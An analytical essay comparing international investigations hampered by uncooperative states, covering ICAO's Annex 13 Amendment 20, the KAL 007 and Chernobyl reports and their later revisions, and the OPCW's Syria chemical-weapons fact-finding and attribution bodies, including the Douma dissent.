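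Russia had consented to both procedures in advance by joining the two treaties, but it rejected the results. It withdrew from the ICAO case in 2024. The Kremlin called the European judgment null and void, and Russia had already passed a law in 2022 against carrying out the court's new rulings. Russia did appeal the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, as the Chicago Convention allows, and so at least accepted that the treaty still provides the way to settle the dispute.

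### Amendment 20

Annex 13 did not require Ukraine to give up its investigation in 2014. Iran kept control of the investigation into the airliner its own forces shot down in 2020. On 27 March 2026, ICAO's Council approved Amendment 20 to the annex, which addresses such conflicts of interest. ICAO said in its announcement that after some recent accidents, which it did not name, states had suspected "unlawful interference" (the aviation term for acts such as hijacking, sabotage and attacks) and had stopped the safety investigation or transferred it entirely to other organisations. The final report then came late or not at all.

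The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes each item in the draft amendment. A new note clarifies that a state must finish a safety investigation and publish its report even if the cause was an attack. A new attachment encourages a state with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body, or to invite ICAO to observe. ICAO's announcement adds that third states may also observe, and that the lead state should promptly give the public verified facts. The amendment also requires states to send ICAO their final reports for aircraft over 2,250 kilograms, down from 5,700.

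These changes are weaker than they sound. ICAO announced that new standards "will ensure" that conflicts of interest do not halt or compromise investigations. But according to the foreword of Annex 13, notes are not part of the standards, and attachments are only supplementary material or guidance. The duty to investigate already existed, so the note mostly removes an excuse for stopping, and the advice on conflicts of interest is voluntary.

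A smaller edit may matter more because it changes a binding standard. The standard currently gives investigators unrestricted access to "all available evidential material", and the amendment deletes "available". The Commission explains that the word could be read as a condition on access, especially to sensitive data. Without that word, a military that holds radar records of a shootdown will find it harder to argue that they are unavailable to investigators. It could still refuse to hand them over, and ICAO could not seize them.

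The amendment applies from 23 November 2028. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2026) committed EU members to support it and noted that any state may still notify ICAO of a difference.

Governments will therefore be able to cite ICAO guidance when they press a state to delegate an investigation. That could embarrass a government that wants to appear cooperative, but it may not persuade one that expects the report to find against it. Ukraine had unusually good reasons to delegate in 2014. It couldn't reach the wreckage, it needed foreign governments to believe the findings, and it presumably thought they would clear its forces of firing the missile.

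## Korean Air Lines 007 and Chernobyl: findings revised when evidence arrived

Investigators who can't get the evidence they need can wait for it or report on what they have. The international bodies that investigated Korean Air Lines 007 and Chernobyl in the 1980s reported while the Soviet Union was withholding information that would have changed their findings. Both reported again within ten years, after Soviet or Russian authorities had released more, so readers can check how reliable the first reports were.

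### Flight 007 without the recorders

On 31 August 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 left Alaska for Seoul. The Boeing 747 strayed about 500 kilometres north of its route and crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin, both Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board.

*ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders* (Augustin, 1998) traces the argument that followed in ICAO's Council. On 16 September the Council passed a resolution telling ICAO's Secretary General to determine the facts and technical aspects of the flight and its destruction. The resolution also deplored the shooting and called such force incompatible with "elementary considerations of humanity". India abstained, having argued that judgement should wait for the facts. The principle hardly depended on the facts, but the Council had criticised the government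 whose cooperation it needed for the inquiry.

The Soviet Union refused to admit ICAO's investigators. It said that only Soviet authorities could investigate on Soviet territory, and that neither the Chicago Convention nor its rules on accident investigation provided for a visit by an ICAO team. It sent a preliminary report by its own commission instead. According to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of ICAO's later report, Soviet divers salvaged the flight recorders within about two months of the crash. The Soviet authorities therefore had the recorders when the Secretary General presented his findings in December, but kept this secret.

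In his report, the Secretary General acknowledged that the investigators lacked the recorders and the Soviet ground communications, and had worked from "limited hard evidence and facts, circumstantial evidence, assumptions and calculations". He told the Council that he would issue a supplement if more evidence appeared.

The report offered two possible explanations for the aircraft's course. The crew might have unknowingly left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading instead of having it follow the route stored in the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's position from its own movements. Or they might have entered the starting longitude wrong by ten degrees, so that the system guided them along the wrong path. The investigators discounted the Soviet claim that the aircraft had been spying.

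The investigators were firmer about the Soviet side. They found that the authorities had assumed the aircraft was on an intelligence mission and had not made exhaustive efforts to identify it. But the investigators had no Soviet recordings, so they said they could not fully assess whether the fighters had followed the procedures for warning a civil aircraft.

ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, reviewed the report early in 1984 and was even more cautious. It found the explanations for the aircraft's course difficult to endorse because each left something unexplained. In March the Council nevertheless condemned the shooting and deplored the Soviet refusal to cooperate, by 20 votes to 2 with 9 abstentions. The Soviet Union called the report incomplete and biased. The report was incomplete, largely because the Soviet Union had not cooperated. According to Augustin, the Australian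 representative guessed that Moscow would already have produced the missing information if it had supported the Soviet position.

### What the recorders settled

In October 1992, Russia released Soviet documents on the shooting. They confirmed most of what the United States, Japan and South Korea had said about it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. In December those three governments and Russia jointly asked ICAO to complete its investigation, and in January 1993 Russia handed over the original recorder tapes.

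ICAO assigned six people to the work, two of them part-time. It told its Council that the team had visited all four countries, met three of the Soviet divers and arranged for French specialists to process the tapes. The team's report, *Destruction of Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 on 31 August 1983*, came out in June 1993.

The party under investigation had held the tapes for nine years, so the investigators had to consider whether they were genuine. They examined the tapes physically and compared them with other records. For instance, they matched the fighter pilot's radio calls of "launch" and "target is destroyed" with the explosion on the airliner's recorders. The United States also gave them a National Security Agency transcript of the Soviet fighters' radio traffic, and Japan supplied its air traffic control tape. A forger would have had to make the Soviet tapes agree with records held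 by other governments, and the investigators found no contradictions.

| Question | 1983 report | 1993 report | What happened to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the aircraft leave its route? | Autopilot on a fixed heading, or a wrong starting position | Autopilot on a fixed heading | Narrowed to one explanation |
| Did the crew know they were off course? | No evidence that they did | No evidence that they did, even on the cockpit recording | Became firmer |
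| Did they stray deliberately? | Spying discounted | No sign that they kept the heading deliberately | Became firmer |
| What did Soviet commanders believe? | That it was an intelligence aircraft | That it was an American RC-135, with some doubt remaining | Changed in part |
| Did they try hard to identify it? | No exhaustive efforts | No exhaustive efforts, as it was about to leave Soviet airspace | Stood, with a reason added |
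| Did they try to reach it by radio? | Too little evidence to assess | No | New finding |

The recorders showed that the aircraft had held a heading of about 245 degrees from three minutes after take-off until the missile struck, more than five hours later. Only the autopilot could have held it so steadily. The investigators concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched to the navigation system too late, when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles from the planned route. Beyond that distance the system could not take over, and the aircraft kept its heading. On the cockpit recording, the crew chat casually while the fighters approach.

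The new evidence about the Soviet decision was more damaging. Commanders had assumed, as the 1983 report described, that the aircraft was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. They assumed this partly because one had been flying near the airliner's path off Kamchatka. But the tapes showed that they had doubts. About nine minutes before the missile hit, an officer said that the aircraft might be carrying passengers. The others discussed whether it was showing lights. Someone reasoned that without lights it could not be a passenger plane, and they then confirmed the order to destroy it.

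The recordings also disproved the Soviet representative's claim to ICAO's Council in December 1983 that the fighters had twice tried to call the airliner on the emergency frequency. The investigators found that the fighters had not tried to contact it on that frequency or any other. Ground control had told the fighter pilot to fire his cannon and flash his lights, but nobody could establish how far he was from the airliner when he did so.

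Even with full cooperation, the investigators could not determine whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit. They were also unable to meet the fighter pilot, and ICAO relied on interviews he had given to the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1991.

### Agreement on the facts, but not the conclusions

Neither Russia nor South Korea was satisfied with the 1993 report. South Korea's observer at the Council thought the investigators were "too conclusive" in attributing the aircraft's course to human error. Augustin suggests he may have been thinking of the airline's liability. The Russian representative denied that the efforts to identify the aircraft had been inadequate. He also said there had been no doubt that it was military, but the command recordings contradict this.

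*Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (UKREP ICAO, 1993), a telegram from Britain's delegation, explains how the ICAO Council avoided a quarrel over the investigators' report. Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States were all prepared to accept the sections on facts and analysis. The Council treated the conclusions, which went beyond its request to establish facts, as the investigators' own views, then published the whole report without endorsing it.

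This was a sensible result, though it looks evasive. Four governments with very different interests had accepted the same account of what happened, and anyone could read the conclusions and judge whether they followed. A fight over endorsing the conclusions might have broken that agreement without adding any evidence for them.

Russia kept its own explanation. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007* reported in 1993 that Moscow's latest official report still blamed the crew. The same view seems to remain on the website of the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, where the text under "Probable cause" suggests that the crew may have followed the route intentionally, which is nearly the opposite of ICAO's finding. The text doesn't name its author, but it defends the Soviet air force's actions and is probably the Russian commission's. It also concedes that the evidence does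 not fully confirm its theory.

### The Soviet account of Chernobyl

The Soviet Union was much more forthcoming after reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded on 26 April 1986. By 9 May it had told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would share information, and on 21 May the agency's board called a meeting of nuclear safety experts. The IAEA said the purpose was to help member states learn from the accident. The mandate was for discussion, and the experts had no independent evidence to check what the Soviet Union told them.

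Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna over five days in late August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's director general, then produced *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The IAEA describes it as an "agreed report" that the Soviet team prepared jointly with INSAG's members and other experts, so the party under examination helped write the findings.

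INSAG looked back on this in a second report, INSAG-7, which the agency published as *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The Soviet experts had said that the operators accidentally made the reactor unstable while preparing a test, by breaking an unlikely combination of rules. INSAG's members found this plausible and did not try to construct other explanations, although they recognised that some were possible. They lacked the evidence to examine whether the rules made sense for that type of reactor.

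The first report, INSAG-1, was plainly dependent on the Soviet Union. It also warned, in a passage INSAG-7 quotes, that it would be "surprising indeed" if a report produced so quickly proved "correct in every detail". But it stated some details with great confidence. INSAG-1 said that normal safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, a claim that rested on oral statements by Soviet experts and turned out to be false. It also said that an automatic shutdown the operators had blocked "would have saved the reactor". The general warning was of little help to readers because it didn't identify which statements to doubt.

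ICAO's first report was more useful in this respect because it linked specific gaps in the evidence to specific questions. ICAO also had an easier task, because it knew that it had no flight recorders and no Soviet tapes. INSAG had five days of presentations from leading scientists and no obvious sign that anything important was missing. METR and Redwood's investigators faced the same difficulty as INSAG with OpenAI's transcripts in 2026, and overcame it by measuring how much was missing.

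### How the control rods made things worse

Late in 1986, some outside analysts fed the Soviet data into their own models and could not reproduce the power surge that the Soviet scientists had described. They looked for another mechanism and found a likely one in the control rods.

Inserting control rods slows a nuclear chain reaction because the rods absorb the neutrons that sustain it. In an emergency, operators insert all of them at once. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, the relevant rods each had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing section. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so the graphite made the rods more effective in normal use by keeping water out of the space they left when withdrawn.

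When a control rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite section sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, and the reaction there briefly sped up. The rod took 18 seconds to descend fully, so its absorbing section could not quickly offset this.

The reactor's second weakness was that the reaction could speed up when the cooling water boiled, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The faster reaction then produced more heat and more steam. With most of the control rods withdrawn, this effect became strong enough to make the whole reactor unstable.

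On the night of the accident, the operators could not bring the power back up to the planned 700 megawatts, and they ran the test at 200 with almost all the control rods withdrawn. During the test, four of the eight pumps slowed, so less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam. The emergency shutdown then drove the rods in. INSAG concluded in 1992 that inserting the rods was probably decisive, though it said nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge.

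Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Engineers had discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but made none. The Soviet scientists who spoke in Vienna in 1986 had not mentioned it, and INSAG wrote that its first report "would have been different" if they had.

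### What INSAG withdrew and what it kept

INSAG-7 withdrew several accusations against the operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, although one should have. The chief engineer had authorised them to switch off the emergency cooling system, and INSAG did not think this had affected the accident. Procedures also required them to block the automatic shutdown that would supposedly have saved the reactor. INSAG now thought this shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

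INSAG upheld one violation, that the operators had left too few control rods in the core, but interpreted it differently. The operators apparently thought the minimum was meant to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that going below it made the reactor more unstable. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test.

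INSAG still held the operators partly responsible. It called their critical actions "most ill judged", and some of its harshest criticism was of their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. It also stated that it was not retracting the first report. It had changed the weight it gave to the operators' mistakes relative to the design that made those mistakes catastrophic.

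The revision also widened the idea of safety culture, a term INSAG coined in 1986. It means, roughly, that everyone involved in running a dangerous plant puts safety first, and that managers and regulators make this possible. The first report had criticised the lack of safety culture in the plant's operation. By 1992 INSAG had extended this criticism to Soviet designers, manufacturers and regulators, who had approved a reactor that broke many of the country's own design requirements. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had already pointed to the design problems, but Chernobyl's operators had never learned its causes.

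The second report also relied heavily on Soviet sources, mainly two expert committees whose findings did not always agree with other evidence. On one point it cited a private communication from Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer. A Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison over the accident, and he had an obvious interest in clearing himself. But INSAG printed both committees' reports in full as annexes, so readers could check how it had used them. It also warned that further information might change the account of the accident again. A critic writing in Nuclear Engineering International argued that the second report still contained an error about the cooling water, which he said he had reported to the IAEA in 1987.

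### What the first reports cost

One explanation in ICAO's first report later proved wrong, but the investigators had offered it only as a possibility. The delay probably did more harm than the mistake, because for ten years nobody could rule out the alternatives. *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993) describes how accusations of cover-ups multiplied in that time. After Sayle defended the fixed-heading explanation in an earlier article, a critic published a long rebuttal in The New York Review of Books, saying he had ignored evidence against an accident.

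The lack of recorders did not delay most of the safety work. In 1984, ICAO's member states agreed to write into the Chicago Convention that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and ICAO published a manual on intercepting them. Neither step depended on knowing why flight 007 had strayed. Few people noticed when the 1993 report gave the answer, and an article in the South China Morning Post complained that no major television network had mentioned it.

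INSAG's mistake was more serious because it gave an international body's backing to accusations against particular people. The court that convicted Dyatlov in 1987 had the Soviet authorities' own case, and there is no sign that it needed INSAG's help. But anyone defending the operators had to argue against an international report as well.

The effect on other reactors is harder to judge. INSAG heard that Soviet engineers began fixing the remaining RBMK reactors immediately after the accident. They added absorbers to the core, sped up the emergency shutdown and displayed the control rod figure in the control room. If this is right, the misleading report did not stop the engineers from correcting the design, even though the official account blamed the staff. But foreign governments had less reason to press for those changes, or to ask whether they were enough, while they believed the operators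 were mainly at fault.

Foreign specialists could have known about the problem with the control rods from 1987, when Soviet experts acknowledged it, but INSAG did not publish its correction until 1992. Unlike a state leading an air accident investigation, INSAG had no stated duty to reopen its findings.

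## Chemical weapons in Syria: separate bodies for what happened and who did it

INSAG explained the Chernobyl explosion and blamed the operators in the same report, so when the explanation changed, it had to revise the blame as well. For chemical attacks in Syria, governments gave these tasks to different bodies. One could report only whether someone had used chemical weapons, and another then tried to identify who had used them.

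All three bodies involved the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty that bans such weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

| | Fact-Finding Mission | Joint Investigative Mechanism | Investigation and Identification Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | The OPCW's Director-General in 2014, with Syria's consent | The UN Security Council in 2015, unanimously | The OPCW's member states in 2018, by majority vote |
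| Question | Did anyone use toxic chemicals as weapons? | Who was involved, where the mission had found use or likely use? | The same, for cases the mechanism had not reported on |
| Who chose its leaders | The Director-General | The UN Secretary-General, in coordination with the Director-General | The Director-General |
| Standard of proof | None in its terms; "high degree of confidence" at first, "reasonable grounds" in the Douma case | At least "sufficient" evidence, with "substantial" and "overwhelming" above it | "Reasonable grounds" |

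### Why the first mission could not name anyone

The division began with a UN team that investigated alleged attacks in Syria in 2013. At a press conference recorded by the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria, Angela Kane, the UN's head of disarmament, said the team's task was to find out "whether, not who". Its leader, the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, said that establishing responsibility would take more effort and resources, and that the team was "not free as the police force would be".

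The need for Syria's consent was probably a stronger reason to keep the two questions separate in 2014, when reports spread of chlorine attacks on Syrian villages. In its summary of the first mission, the OPCW (2014) based the mission's authority on the Director-General's general duty to uphold the treaty, on support from the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council, and on Syria's acceptance. Syria also agreed to the mission's terms, which the OPCW (2015) later published. The team's task was to "gather facts regarding the allegations", and the terms did not mention responsibility. The Director-General chose the members but, at Syria's request, promised a "balanced composition". Syria would receive the members' names in advance and a share of every environmental sample they took. A government that expected to be blamed could accept these terms more easily than an investigation of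 its air force.

Syria's consent was not enough for the team to reach the villages, because all the reported attacks had occurred in areas the government did not control. The team negotiated a route to the town of Kafr Zita with both the government and the armed opposition, and each promised in writing to observe a ceasefire. On 27 May 2014, a roadside bomb hit the convoy, gunmen briefly held some of its members, and the team never reached the town.

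Chlorine is also hard to investigate long after an attack. It has many ordinary uses and doesn't persist, so finding a trace of it in a village proves little. The mission instead interviewed witnesses outside Syria, and found with a "high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine repeatedly and systematically as a weapon. Many witnesses had heard helicopters, and only the government was known to be flying any. This pointed clearly to the government, but the mission had no mandate to say who was responsible.

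### The mechanism that named the perpetrators

On 7 August 2015, the Security Council voted to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments involved in each chemical attack. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015), Establishing Mechanism to Identify Perpetrators* (2015) records that all fifteen members voted in favour, including Russia, Syria's ally. The JIM could investigate only incidents that the OPCW mission had already found to involve, or probably involve, the use of chemicals as weapons.

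Three people, initially from Argentina, Albania and Germany, led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). In its *First report* (2016), they said that they were not a court and could not determine criminal liability. They would name a party only if they had at least "sufficient" evidence, meaning credible and reliable evidence.

In practice, they had less access than Syria was obliged to give. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015) reminded Syria of its duty to cooperate, including by giving full access to places, people and materials. But the JIM could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and it had no means of protecting witnesses. It made no field visits for its first nine cases because of the fighting.

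The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism reached a conclusion in four of its nine cases, according to its *Fourth report* (2016). The panel found that Syrian government helicopters had dropped devices that released toxic chemicals in three cases, and that Islamic State had fired shells filled with sulfur mustard in the fourth. In the other five, it found inconsistencies it couldn't resolve. For instance, it knew that Syrian forces had bombed Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014, but someone had removed the remains of the alleged device, and the panel couldn't link them to the place where it was supposed to have landed. The panel would probably have overlooked that problem if it had been determined to blame Syria.

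Syria's handling of its own records did not help its case. It told the investigators that no flight plans existed for the period. But in October 2016, in long comments on their findings, it mentioned that a Syrian committee had reviewed the flight plans. The panel asked where the committee had obtained them. A year later, Syria still had not sent the results of the committee's investigation.

The last two cases show how the JIM reasoned. In September 2016, mortar shells containing sulfur mustard landed in the village of Umm Hawsh and injured two women. Syria reported the incident to the OPCW. The shells had a range of one or two kilometres and came from the east or south-east, so only Islamic State or the Syrian Democratic Forces, who held the village, could have fired them. Islamic State's positions lay in that direction, and the Syrian Democratic Forces had no known history of using mustard.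 The panel was "confident" that Islamic State was responsible.

The second case was the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) considered eight scenarios and narrowed the question to whether the sarin came from an aerial bomb or a device on the ground. Experts thought a heavy object travelling at high speed had made the crater, and that an explosion on the ground would have done more damage nearby. A laboratory found that the sarin was most likely made with a chemical from Syria's original stockpile. The report noted that this identified the source of the chemical but not who had released the sarin.

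Syria's statements about the air raid also conflicted. The government had said publicly that it bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday, but an air force representative told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked it that day. Forensic experts dated video of the explosions to shortly before seven in the morning. The panel again said it was "confident" in its conclusion, which was that Syria was responsible.

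It acknowledged some irregularities, including hospital records that put patients' admissions before the attack, but did not think they undermined the finding. It had also not visited the town, which was controlled by an armed group the UN listed as terrorist, and where someone had filled the crater with concrete. Investigators visited the airbase the aircraft had allegedly flown from, but took no samples because they thought they had little chance of finding traces of one bomb. They may have been right, but sampling would have taken little effort and removed an objection.

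### How the vetoes ended it

Naming those responsible had consequences that establishing the facts alone did not. The resolution that created the JIM repeated the Security Council's decision to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria broke an earlier resolution against using chemical weapons. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions that Western governments had proposed on the basis of the JIM's first findings. A government that wanted to protect Syria could therefore either keep blocking each penalty or stop the investigators from naming anyone.

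The JIM's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. On 24 October, two days before its report on Khan Shaykhun was due, the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Bolivia also voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* summarises the Russian ambassador's argument that members should read the report before deciding. This was reasonable, but supporters of the early vote had a practical reason not to wait, since a late renewal in 2016 had caused the JIM to lose experienced staff and left it unable to work for months.

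On 16 November, with the report available, the Council voted again. The American draft received eleven votes to two, as before, with China and Egypt abstaining this time, and Russia vetoed it. Bolivia then introduced Russia's draft, which received four votes in favour, seven against and four abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, that draft would have kept the JIM but expressed regret that its investigators had not visited the sites and lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence. It would also have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the airbase.

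Other members besides Russia had doubts about the methods. Ethiopia had some about the latest report but still voted for renewal, and Egypt wanted investigators to visit the sites. The missing chain of custody was a real weakness, but Syria had given the OPCW mission its own samples from Khan Shaykhun, and laboratories found sarin in those too.

The vote of 17 November is harder to explain by concern about methods. Japan proposed extending the JIM for just thirty days, during which the Secretary-General would suggest changes to its structure and methodology that reflected Council members' views (United Nations, 2017). Russia vetoed this as well, and the mandate expired that night (UN News, *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel*, 2017).

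On 10 April 2018, three days after the attack on Douma, twelve Council members voted for an American proposal to create a successor, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian alternative received six votes. It would have left the Council to decide who was responsible after reading the investigators' report, so Russia could have vetoed any finding of responsibility.

### Attribution by majority vote

Britain took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018) noted that the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, had called the lack of attribution a "major gap". On 27 June 2018, a special session of member states voted to let the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records 82 votes in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions. Members also rejected five amendments, and Burundi withdrew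 a rival draft.

Under the OPCW's rules, the decision needed support from two-thirds of the states voting for or against, and it received 77%. Fifty governments voted against it or abstained, and it would have fallen six votes short if abstentions had counted toward the total.

Russia objected that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", according to AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018). The treaty does not explicitly empower the organisation to name a guilty government, but it requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. al-bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal, apparently meant to obstruct the new body, failed in the autumn. Members then passed a budget that included money for the body's work.

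The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) inside the OPCW's own staff. Like the JIM, it starts from the fact-finding mission's results and is not a court. Its standard of "reasonable grounds" is common in UN inquiries and well below what a criminal court needs to convict. The third report (OPCW, 2023) describes even the IIT's mandate as "to establish the facts". The team's coordinator said it was up to the OPCW's political bodies and the courts to decide what to do about its findings.

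Syria refused to cooperate with the IIT. In April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later, member states suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reported that Syria's delegate had asked member states to "reject the fabricated allegations". The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, compared the votes by region and found none where more states opposed the measure than supported it.

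### Douma: two weeks' delay and a finding that implied more

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus. The rebels who held the town surrendered the next day, and Syrian and Russian forces took control of the site. The fact-finding mission's team reached Damascus on 14 April, the day the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets in retaliation. Syrian and Russian officials said they could not yet guarantee the team's safety in Douma. On 18 April a UN security team went ahead to check and came under fire. The inspectors first entered the town on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

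By then the bodies were buried, and the inspectors never examined them. Western governments suspected that Syria or Russia had used the time to remove evidence, while Russia maintained that rebels or rescue workers had staged the attack before the town fell. The delay made both claims harder to disprove.

On 1 March 2019, the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and said the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It found no sign of a nerve agent. The inspectors had seen two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace above the apartments where most of the victims died and the other on a bed in another building. The mission asked engineering experts outside the OPCW how the cylinders could have got there, and the experts found the damage consistent with a fall from a height.

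The mission did not say who was responsible. But only the government's side had aircraft over Douma, so a finding that the cylinders had fallen from the air would largely settle who had sent them. This made the fact-finders' technical analysis as politically important as an accusation. In some earlier cases, several armed groups could have fired a shell, and identifying the one responsible took further work.

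### The dissent

In May 2019, a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had visited the sites. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The cylinder on the terrace lay over a hole in the concrete, but seemed to him too lightly damaged to have made it. A nearby roof had a similar hole, which suggested that a mortar or artillery shell might have caused both. He also could not see how the second cylinder could have come through a roof and ended up on a bed in the condition inspectors found it.

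The mission had considered whether a shell made the hole and thought it unlikely because the terrace lacked fragment marks. It thought the second cylinder had lost speed breaking through the ceiling, then hit the floor and bounced onto the bed. Henderson had identified a real puzzle, but the absence of fragment marks is a serious problem for his explanation of the hole.

Further leaks, from November 2019, concerned a second inspector who had worked on the mission. In June 2018 he had complained that managers had edited a draft to make the chemical evidence look stronger than it was. He wrote that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which might have come from ordinary sources such as household bleach. Toxicologists consulted that month had also doubted that chlorine could explain what they saw in videos of the victims, who were foaming heavily at the mouth and appeared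 to have collapsed before they could escape, although people can usually smell chlorine and run from it.

The final report based its chemical findings on particular compounds in wood from the sites, which form when reactive chlorine meets natural substances in the wood. These compounds are better evidence than a general trace of chlorine. The mission was less conclusive about the symptoms, conceding that it could not precisely link them to a specific chemical.

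The OPCW commissioned outside investigators to look into the leaks. They reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. They also found that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had given it only minor support, and that the second man had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. Fernando Arias, who was Director-General by then, said the two were not whistle-blowers and could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views.

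These facts gave readers some reason to discount the dissent, since most of the work had happened after the second inspector left. But the investigators' mandate was to examine a breach of confidentiality, so they did not test the engineering or the chemistry. An employer that responds to a technical objection by describing the objector's role will persuade few people who already distrust it. The month before, Russia had organised a meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video.

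The OPCW could have avoided some of this by publishing Henderson's assessment itself, alongside its engineers' response. Admiral Dubasov's disagreement in 1905 was part of the official record, and readers could see that the other commissioners had considered it. Even a weak dissent looks like something the organisation was afraid to publish when it first appears as a leak.

### The attribution of 2023

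The IIT investigated Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. It examined satellite images, 70 environmental and biomedical samples, and 66 witness statements. Outside experts simulated the cylinders' fall and modelled how gas would have spread through the building. The team tested several explanations, including that the attack was staged, which the evidence did not support.

On 27 January 2023, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit, and dropped both cylinders between 7:10 and 7:40 in the evening. The OPCW (2023) announced that the gas had killed 43 people, whom the team had identified by name, and said the conclusion rested on agreement between several separate analyses. Rozei (2023), in *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*, counted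 this as the fifth attack the team had attributed to Syria.

The team also addressed the toxicologists' doubt. The cylinder on the terrace had ruptured and released chlorine very quickly, so extremely high concentrations spread down through the building. People exposed to that much gas might have had little time to escape. The cylinder in the bedroom had opened only partly and leaked slowly, and nobody died there.

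This explains the whole event better than the dissenters' account does. Anyone who staged the attack in a town under bombardment would have had to put both cylinders in place, damage the roofs convincingly, and either kill 43 people with chlorine or collect that many bodies. But the IIT worked for the same Director-General as the mission whose finding it built on. Readers who believed that the OPCW had suppressed a dissent in 2019 had no reason to trust a second OPCW team more than the first.

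Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose inspectors returned the following year. Medical workers who had treated victims in Douma then said that Assad's officials had pressed them to deny that there had been a chemical attack. In April 2018, Russia had brought witnesses from Douma to The Hague to say that no such attack had occurred, and their testimony was some of the best-known evidence for staging. The medical workers' accounts undermine that testimony but are less useful for establishing how the cylinders arrived.

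Investigators can no longer settle that question by re-examining the cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them, at a site it had not been authorised to move them to. The new access is more likely to help identify those responsible. EA WorldView, a blog, reports that the IIT identified four people from an air force unit but withheld their names. The old government's military records may show who gave the order.

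### Whether separation protected the fact-finders

Annex 13 keeps blame out of air accident reports partly so that witnesses will speak openly. In Syria, separating what happened from who did it did more to secure the government's consent than to encourage witnesses. Syria let the mission in, reported attacks to it, supplied samples and received samples in return. Until 2017 the separation also gave the mission some protection from accusations of bias, because Russia and Syria directed most of their criticism at the JIM.

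But the way the bodies worked together always limited this protection. Both the JIM and the IIT could act only after the mission had found that someone had used a chemical weapon. A government that expected the next body to blame it could therefore try to discredit the mission's finding so that it would not have to dispute the next one. The JIM also used the mission's interviews and samples, so any flaw in them could weaken its conclusions.

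The protection largely failed over Douma. The 2018 vote may have contributed, because it moved attribution from a joint body that reported to the Security Council into the fact-finders' own organisation. Suspicious readers could then treat everything the OPCW published as part of a single case against Syria. But in April 2018, two months before the vote, Russia was already claiming that the Douma attack was staged, and the origin of the cylinders would have been just as incriminating if the two bodies had been in separate organisations.

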